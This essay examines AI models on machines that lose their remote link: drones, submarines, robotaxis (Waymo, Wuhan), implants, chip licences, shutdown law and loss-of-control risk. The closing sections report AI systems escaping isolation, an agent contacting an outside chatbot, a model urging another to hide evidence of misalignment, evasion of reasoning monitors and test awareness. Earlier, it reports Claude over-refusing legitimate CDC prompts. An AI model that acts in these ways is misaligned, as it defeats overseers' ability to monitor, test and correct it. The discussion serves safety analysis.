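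Attacks of this kind have worked on widely used chips. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch and an early Jetson board. The code was in read-only memory, so NVIDIA couldn't fix the chips it had already sold. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic in servers with Intel and AMD processors. It extracted attestation keys and could also defeat the attestation that protects AI work on NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against someone with physical access, which an army has once it captures a drone.

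The clock may be the easiest part to attack. The expiry check that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested on a Raspberry Pi relied on the device's own clock, and their experiment didn't simulate an attacker with physical access to the device. A designer can avoid relying on a clock by limiting the lease to a set amount of use, such as 50 hours of running time, which the hardware counts down. This requires a counter that nobody can reset, and a captured machine keeps its unused hours for as long as it is switched off.

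An enemy who extracts the model's weights from one device can also run the model without a lease on any suitable computer. Suppose an enemy recovers 100 drones that all carry the same model, and has a 1 percent chance of extracting the weights from each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. With three captured submarines, it would be only 3 percent. Leases are therefore much better suited to a few expensive machines than to cheap drones that crash by the thousand. They also require more care than some builders take, since the code on the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia wasn't even encrypted.

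### Licences for chips

Leases can't limit an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights unencrypted. Some researchers would put the limit on the chip instead. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building controls into data-centre AI chips, partly to enforce export rules. The same year, James Petrie worked out a simple version of one such control, the offline licence. A chip would stop working without a current licence from a regulator, and its owner could load the licence without connecting the chip to a network.

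Petrie thought makers could add this to some existing chips within a year by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. NVIDIA's H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features. A physical attack could still defeat the licence, but the attacker would have to repeat it on every chip. This is an advantage over leasing a model, where one successful theft is enough.

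Chip licences would give regulators some control over the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs more memory than a server with eight data-centre chips has, so the people who run it depend on chips that a regulator could license. Licences would not affect someone running a smaller model on a laptop. A licence would apply to everything a chip does, so withdrawing it from a hosting company over one abusive customer would stop the work of its other customers. Owners of chips already sold would have little reason to install the update needed for licensing.

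Offline licences for AI chips were still only a design in these papers. US legislators started with a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In August, NVIDIA argued that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could use them too. By December, it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Location checks would help a government find smuggled chips but wouldn't stop those chips from running.

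### Leaving abilities out of the model

A developer who can't control where a model runs can still try to limit what it can do. In the most encouraging test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about these weapons but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated questions. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the weapons, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

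That attack would still be cheap. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens need about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations. One H100 could do this in about nine hours and would cost perhaps $30 to rent. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text would be harder, which offers some protection against an amateur but much less against a state.

Hacking ability is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that this ability came from security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

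Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the older K3's score as 33.3 percent, so the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

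Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with an open release, not to make the model harmless. It believes that open models also help defenders check old code. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so the trimmed Kimi was less capable on this test than a model people could already download, and the untrimmed one would have been more capable. This standard is reasonable for a single release, but the limit rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

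The missing skills matter more if there are no other barriers. British and American government institutes tested K3 and found that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor other offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Users can also try to train the skills back in. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, and anyone with enough computing power can train it further. Moonshot compared the two versions as it had trained them, without any attempt to restore the missing skills.

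Developers can also train a model to resist such changes. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, then adjust the original weights so that the attack gains less. In simplified form, they look for weights *w* that minimise:

L(w) = E_useful(w) − λ E_harmful(A(w))

A(w) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and the two E terms are the model's errors on useful and harmful tasks. Subtracting the harmful-task error favors weights that leave the model bad at harmful tasks even after the attack, and λ sets how much this term counts. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the protection with fairly small changes to the attack. A real attacker can keep trying attacks that the developers didn't simulate in training for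 as long as it takes.

### Who holds the switch

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely, a Ukrainian businessman told CNN. The thieves were reportedly looking for experts to bypass the lock, and could still have sold the machines for parts.

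The writer Cory Doctorow warned that a company that can disable a tractor in Chechnya can also disable one in Ukraine or Iowa, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. Hackers had already done something similar on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, when they broke into the network that manages Viasat's satellite internet service and used it to disable tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia.

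Misuse of a lease is less dangerous than misuse of an instant off switch. If an intruder blocks renewals or a supplier refuses them, a recently renewed machine keeps running for most of its lease, so the owner has time to respond. Longer leases give honest customers more protection from their supplier, but they also let thieves use a stolen machine for longer.

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic denied having a switch to disable Claude. The company refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the Pentagon's main memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation raised concern about whether the company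 would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

The evidence on access favours Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found in August that the company "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to a deployed model, and that the government had backed away from its earlier claim. The government's version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring can't change what the model does. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. The judge rejected this and set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one law.

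The appeals court that sided with the department in September applied a broader law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's own account of the threats. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

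The majority's argument that Anthropic shapes Claude through training has some force, whatever the law's exact meaning. A trained refusal works without a communications link, and it can obstruct a legitimate customer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The district court found no sign of malice in these refusals. But a customer who can't inspect a model's training may have trouble telling a clumsy safeguard from a deliberate restriction.

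A lease would have made the Pentagon's fear much more realistic. If its copies of Claude had needed Anthropic's approval every 30 days, Anthropic could have withheld renewal when the talks failed in late February, and the copies would have stopped by the end of March. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it probably couldn't have replaced them that quickly. Any military is unlikely to accept such an arrangement for a system it depends on. It would want to hold the renewal key itself, and the lease would then protect the model against thieves but give the maker no control over how the military used it.

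A possible compromise is to split the key, so that renewal requires signatures from any two of three holders, such as the maker, the customer and an outside body. No single holder could then shut the model down or keep a withdrawn one running. If an intruder had a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least two would be about 0.7 percent. But one government might be able to pressure two holders in its territory. After losing much of its Starshield service to a decision made in another country, Ukraine might insist on holding two of the three keys, which would leave the maker with no say.

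## Civilian machines that lose their connection

Civilian machines run AI on board for some of the same reasons as combat drones. A robotaxi can't wait for someone far away to tell it to brake, and a pacemaker has to keep working in a basement with no signal. But civilian machines rarely have an enemy trying to cut their connection, they can often stop without much harm, and the connection normally comes back.

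| Machine | Why the link is missing | Who exploits its absence | What stopping costs | Does reconnecting restore control? | Who can copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat drone | Jamming, or no radio on board | The enemy | A lost attack, or a crash | Yes, but an attack drone may never reconnect | Anyone who recovers the computer and can read it |
| Spacecraft | Distance, or a planet in the way | Nobody | Missed observations, occasionally the mission | Yes, after the signal delay | The operator |
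| Robotaxi | Poor coverage, a network fault or a power cut | Rarely anyone | Blocked roads and stranded passengers | Usually, though some cars need a person on site | The company, or a thief who breaks into its computers |
| Medical implant | The patient is away from the home monitor | Rarely anyone | Possibly the patient's life | Monitoring returns, but most changes need a clinic visit | The manufacturer |
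| Delivery drone | Gaps in coverage, or interference | Rarely anyone | A late parcel, or damage where it lands | Usually | The company, or a thief who takes the drone |
| Phone assistant | No signal, or the user's choice | A user who wants to avoid monitoring | Very little | Updates and revocation return for a vendor's model, but not for an open-weight one | The vendor, or anyone if the weights are public |

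Unlike an army facing a jammer, a delivery company can usually have its drones fly home whenever they lose their link. If it makes 10,000 deliveries a day and loses the link on 1 in 500, this rule delays 20 parcels a day.

Phone assistants are the exception because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A robotaxi company, for example, owns its cars and can remove their computers if it has to.

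### What a robotaxi's remote staff can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give advice but have no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. The company says hackers therefore can't operate those controls remotely either.

Waymo, which had more than 3,000 robotaxis in six US cities, described a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a query to a pool of remote agents. An agent might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can accept or reject the advice. Most of the time, the car resolves the ambiguity before an agent responds.

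About 70 remote agents are on duty for Waymo worldwide at any moment, or one for every 43 cars, and none watches a particular car continuously. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

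A signal between a Waymo car and a remote agent typically takes 150 milliseconds each way within the United States and 250 milliseconds from abroad. The agent also needs time to look and answer. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, a car at 40 km/h covers 56 metres, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself. Waymo says a car that loses contact with the agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

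All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars, which makes it hard to judge how well the cars would manage alone. The companies also said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, who could not steer the car.

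### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

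Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that it had few problems until about 5 p.m., several hours into the outage, when requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it must have been counting stops, since there weren't that many cars.

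SFCTA also reported 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

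Requests that arrive only slightly faster than agents can handle them can cause delays like these. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they handle 140 a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 28 minutes it holds 280 requests, and a new one waits two minutes. Agents can normally help many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time, but in a power cut hundreds of them need help with the same problem at once.

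The queue may not have been the only cause. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treated the event as an example of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. The late start fits Waymo's explanation, but a failing network could also have caused it, because mobile masts often have backup batteries that last a few hours.

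Even with a perfect link, remote agents might have struggled to clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when each car sends its own request for help.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. The second change applies the military argument for onboard autonomy, but it also makes a car that misjudges a dark intersection less likely to have its decision checked.

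At a hearing in March, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency. A Waymo director answered that their location "had no implications" for the outage and that the company can bring in more agents as demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. He may be right about the location, since a quarter-second delay adds little to a two-minute wait. But the company declined to tell the supervisors how many agents it has per car or when it would have more capacity.

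### The stall in Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China. Gioino (2026) reported that some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped inside for up to two hours. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). Wang notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

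The police suspected an unspecified "system failure". One passenger saw a message in the car that gave a network problem as the cause. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the driving software had triggered a "safe stop". The investigation was still open when these accounts appeared, so Wuhan is only a possible case of a lost link.

If the analysts are right about the safe stop, each car may have worked as designed. Stopping is sensible when a single car on a quiet street can't determine how to proceed. It is much more dangerous on an elevated road where other drivers expect traffic to move, and a hundred cars stopping at once can overwhelm rescue crews. If ten crews each needed 12 minutes per car, the last of 100 cars would be cleared after two hours.

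Pulling over isn't always safe either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later gave up its robotaxi business.

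China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 robo-taxis after the Wuhan stall, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. That limits how many cars can stall at once, but it doesn't change how existing cars respond to a fault.

### What California requires when the link fails

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and remote assistants must be able to immobilise a car. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

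These powers would have helped in the power cut if the cars were still connected. Without a link, the company can't tell a car to leave an area or immobilise it. The state's draft of December 2025 addressed this more directly by requiring companies to use a backup communications network, monitor the link continuously, and describe what the car would do if the link failed or became unreliable (California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025)). The draft therefore let companies choose that behaviour, but made them explain their choice to the regulator before deployment.

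The adopted rules also require companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override. The override works without a remote connection because a firefighter can walk up to a stopped car and move it, which nobody can do with a combat drone in flight. San Francisco officials object to relying on it because moving robotaxis takes firefighters away from fighting fires.

Companies must also report when a car stops in traffic and needs a human driver to move it, and whether several cars stopped together. The second detail should help regulators distinguish unrelated breakdowns from a shared failure like the one in Wuhan.

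### Pacemakers, insulin pumps and delivery drones

A pacemaker sends data to a home monitor, which forwards it to the clinic. If the patient goes camping for a week, the clinic stops receiving data, but the treatment continues because the pacemaker doesn't need the link to keep the heart beating. Switching the device off whenever it lost contact could kill a patient who depends on it.

Changing a pacemaker's software usually requires a clinic visit. In 2017, the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because a hacker near the patient could have changed the pacing or drained the battery. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker kept the heart at 67 beats a minute. Earlier updates had completely disabled 0.003 percent of devices. At that rate, updating every patient's pacemaker would disable about 14. Installing the update remotely would have left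 those patients far from a doctor when their pacemakers failed.

The FDA requires manufacturers of insulin pumps that take commands from other devices to ensure that treatment stays safe when communication is interrupted, lost or restored, and to test what happens if something else goes wrong in the meantime. The Omnipod 5, for example, adjusts insulin automatically using a glucose sensor. If it receives no readings for about 20 minutes, it switches to a cautious background dose. This keeps insulin flowing without basing new decisions on old data, which is a better compromise than many lost-link rules provide.

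EU law has a similar rule for several classes of small drone sold there, which must have a reliable way to regain a lost link or end the flight with less danger to people in the air and on the ground. Delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight normally need separate approval, for which the operator has to explain how it will handle a lost link. In the US, the usual rule for small commercial drones requires the pilot to make sure that the aircraft won't pose an undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason.

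A drone can't stop in mid-air for long, so it needs somewhere to land. In September 2022, a delivery drone belonging to Wing, a sister company of Waymo, made a precautionary landing on power lines near Brisbane, Australia. The landing protected people below from a falling drone, but it cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers, a much greater disruption than a late parcel.

### The stop button in European law

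Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, they must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar means, so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement is important because in Wuhan, a button that stopped every car at once would have made the problem worse.

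The article doesn't require the person to be remote. A hospital could keep a diagnostic system permanently offline and still comply if the doctor beside it can stop it. For a machine that travels alone, this duty is hard to meet without a link, unless the designers can show that onboard rules are enough.

Article 14, which mentions a safe stop, applies only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related products or systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as education and the courts, so an ordinary phone assistant isn't covered. Under the Act's original text, many medical devices are covered, but cars and civil drones, the best-known examples of machines for which stopping can be unsafe, are not directly subject to Article 14. The EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles under other laws.

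The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A jammed attack drone therefore needs no stop button under the Act, but the exclusion doesn't cover a civilian survey drone that runs the same vision network.

Even for the systems it covers, Article 14 isn't yet in force. On June 29, 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a delay of the high-risk rules (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are products or safety parts of products (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis). The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

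Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to AI agents, which people use because they can work with little supervision. The same difficulty applies to robotaxis, since a company that needed one attentive person per car might as well employ drivers.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California came close to a broader requirement in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. It would have applied mainly to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models and not on whether people used them in risky settings.

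In the bill's final wording, a full shutdown meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Critics of earlier drafts had feared that the shutdown duty would make open releases impossible, since developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Under the final wording, a developer could satisfy the duty while thousands of downloaded copies kept running, although the bill's other safety duties would still have applied before release.

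The bill was less clear about whether a developer "controlled" a copy inside a customer's isolated network, which the developer may own but be unable to stop. The answer would probably have depended on the details, and a court might have had to decide.

The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, because once a model helps run a power grid or a city's taxis, switching it off can also harm people. But the bill would have done little about most of the machines in the table, because their onboard models are far too small to qualify.

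### How far the military logic applies

Civilian designers share the military's need for speed and coverage, and they also want machines that keep working when a remote service fails. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing. The robot depended on a language model in the cloud, so families faced losing a working machine. The company later offered software that let owners run the service themselves. With an onboard model, the robot would not have needed that service in the first place.

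The case for letting a machine continue its riskiest work without a link is much weaker in civilian life, where turning back usually just wastes a trip. A civilian company such as Waymo could also learn from the failure by examining its cars' records, then send a correction to the whole fleet.

Civilian outages usually aren't timed to do harm, but a disaster can cause one at a similarly bad moment. An earthquake could damage the mobile network, block roads and fill the streets with ambulances all at once, so robotaxis would most need remote help when their connection was failing. Companies could prepare by simulating a hundred cars losing their connection at once on streets where the traffic lights have also failed, since a test of one car wouldn't reveal the gridlock.

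## What a missing override means for capable AI

A robotaxi's onboard model can do little except drive, so its designers can plan for most of what it might do without a connection. This is much harder for a model that can also write code, make long plans and mislead people. The argument for worrying about such models has four steps:

1. Developers don't trust their most capable models to behave well unsupervised, so they watch them and halt them when something goes wrong.
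2. People elsewhere can't watch or halt a model on a machine that has no link.
3. The models on such machines will become about as capable as those that developers now watch.
4. The safety of these machines will therefore have to rest on evidence gathered before release and on the model's own conduct.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A jammed drone fits that description even if its model does exactly what its crew wanted. People who worry about loss of control usually mean a model that resists its operators. Here the jammer caused the loss, and a model that followed commands before will probably follow them again once the link returns.

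### How much developers rely on watching and halting

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four overlapping safeguards: training a model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The company therefore trains its frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce.

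OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails, so OpenAI's lost-link rule is to stop. That choice is easy in a data centre because halting a calculation, unlike shutting down an aircraft in flight, doesn't endanger people below.

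The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. Two of its requirements are directly relevant to machines without a remote link. Emergency shutdown must remain possible at any point during operation, and people must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI can carry it out. If the AI acts too fast for this, the company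 should slow it down or hold back its outputs until overseers catch up.

A drone violates the shutdown requirement as soon as jamming cuts its link. It may violate the speed requirement even with a good link, because a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 875 metres in 35 seconds. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes its work, which is as long as some small drones can fly. Slowing down would work for a Mars rover but not for a fixed-wing drone, which falls if it flies too slowly.

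Developers differ in how much they rely on monitoring and halting their models. OpenAI puts more emphasis on alignment as a model moves from research to public release, and a company that publishes a model's weights gives up both monitoring and intervention. The arrangements for halting may also have gaps. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues collated, an executive team can authorise a temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody in particular has the job of pausing or restricting one. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have assigned that job without disclosing it.

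OpenAI's experience shows why a company would want to keep the ability to pause and monitor its models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. If the same model had been on a fleet of submarines, the operators would have had to wait for the submarines to surface before they could pause it, and might not have known that anything was wrong.

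### Monitoring that stays on board

Without the link, people elsewhere can't monitor a model, but software on the machine can still do some of the monitoring. AI companies already use other models for most of their monitoring. In Carlucci and colleagues' example, software screens the agents' activity and passes only a few dozen cases a week to people. A second model on the machine could do the same screening and trigger a simple controller to take over.

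An onboard monitor would help, but one as large as the agent would double the memory needed. If the two were copies of the same model, they would probably share blind spots, and companies also recognise a risk that the two could collude. The monitor would also have to make the final decision, since no person could review its alarms. It would therefore be most useful against clearly defined violations, such as an attempt to switch off logging.

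The controller shouldn't need the agent's cooperation to take over. Carlucci and colleagues list shutdowns that an unresponsive program can delay indefinitely, and programs that keep running after the program that started them has stopped. Cutting power to the computer that runs the agent avoids both problems, as long as a separate computer can still land the drone or steer the submarine.

### Whether capable models will run on board

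GovAI forecasts that it will take at least one to three years for today's frontier ability to fit on most drones, which gives people some time to prepare. By then, companies will have run similarly capable models in data centres for a year or more and will have seen some of the ways they fail. But developers will probably have distilled or compressed the onboard model to make it smaller, which can change its behaviour. Experience with the larger models will therefore be a better guide to what kinds of failure to look for than to how often they will happen.

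Large machines may be able to run capable models sooner. Starcloud has already run a language model on a data-centre chip in orbit, and a 26-metre submarine has much more room for computers than a quadcopter. Capable models could therefore be installed first on the vehicles that stay out of contact longest.

A model that fits on a machine won't necessarily be put in charge of it. A $300 drone that only has to reach a vehicle has little need for a model that can write software. An uncrewed submarine that spends weeks out of contact and faces situations its designers didn't foresee has more use for a capable model, but nobody can correct the model's mistakes during those weeks.

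### Isolation as containment

Isolation also limits what a model can do. Without a network connection, a model can't copy itself to another computer, hack a bank or persuade strangers to help it. For a document assistant in a sealed room, this removes most of the ways it could cause a disaster if it misbehaved.

The lack of an override also protects the model from outsiders. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a target for attack. Overseers can shut a system down or change its parameters, so an attacker who forges their commands, bribes them or threatens them gains the same powers. A drone with no receiver can't obey a forged command, or a genuine one that an operator sends under threat.

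Whether this outweighs the loss of override depends on how often wrong attacks and hijackings happen and how much harm each does. In the earlier example of a pilot checking a drone's targets by video, the link prevents 9 wrong attacks per 1,000 flights. If attackers hijack 1 linked flight in 1,000, the link is worth having unless a hijacked flight does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong attack. The balance could shift against the link if one control centre commands the whole fleet, because an intruder there could seize every drone at once.

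OpenAI contains some models by training them without internet access, but it can still monitor and halt them. Jamming cuts a drone off from its own operators as well. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models had used an internal software package service to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate.

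Those controls were settings on a working network. A submarine under an ice shelf has no network to misconfigure, so its isolation is much harder to defeat, but an armed machine can kill without an internet connection. Isolation limits the harm to what the machine itself can reach and destroy. That may be acceptable for a drone with one small warhead, but not for a submarine full of mines.

Confinement is also a much weaker safeguard for a fleet. If an army has already installed a model on 1,000 drones, the model doesn't have to copy itself, and the identical copies are likely to act alike in the same situation even without communicating. A jammer could also cut the drones off from their operators but leave them in contact with one another, because signals weaken with distance. In free space, a signal from a drone 100 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than an equally powerful one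 from an operator 10 km away.

Losing the link also contains the onboard model, but only until the machine reconnects. A submarine may spend six weeks unobserved before technicians connect its computer to the base's network to read the logs. That connection could give a model with hacking skills its first chance to reach other systems. The technicians could instead copy the logs through a one-way gateway, erase everything the model wrote, and reload the approved weights before making any other connection.

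### Evidence from a model that may recognise the test

If nobody can correct the model during a mission, the evidence gathered before launch that it is safe has to be good. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. It will be harder for a model that nobody can halt than for one in the company's own data centre.

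Unlike ordinary software, a capable model that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a mission. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a test. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. In all other situations it misbehaves with probability *p*. The failure rate that testers see is then:

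observed rate = (1 − r) × p

If the model recognises nine in ten tests as tests, 3,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99 in 100, the limit rises to 1 in 10. If it recognises them all, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, the research organisation METR (2026) explained that better results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test, even though recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If future models show much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't settle this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access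 to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. For onboard models, a lost link is one of the most important settings to test, because a capable model could infer from it that nobody is watching. Testers could simulate a lost link while a separate recorder keeps running. They would also have to disguise other clues, since a model can probably use a drone's clock, camera and satellite receiver to distinguish a test range from a battlefield.

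A military could also put recorders on its vehicles for some real missions and recover them afterwards. If the model can't tell which missions are recorded, it can't behave well only on those. This would work for submarines and reconnaissance drones but not for attack drones that destroy themselves.

### Corrigibility when no correction can arrive

Since tests may not settle how a model will behave, researchers have also tried to design systems that accept correction. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called such a system corrigible. A corrigible system should let its operators shut it down or change it, and shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new system it builds is corrigible.

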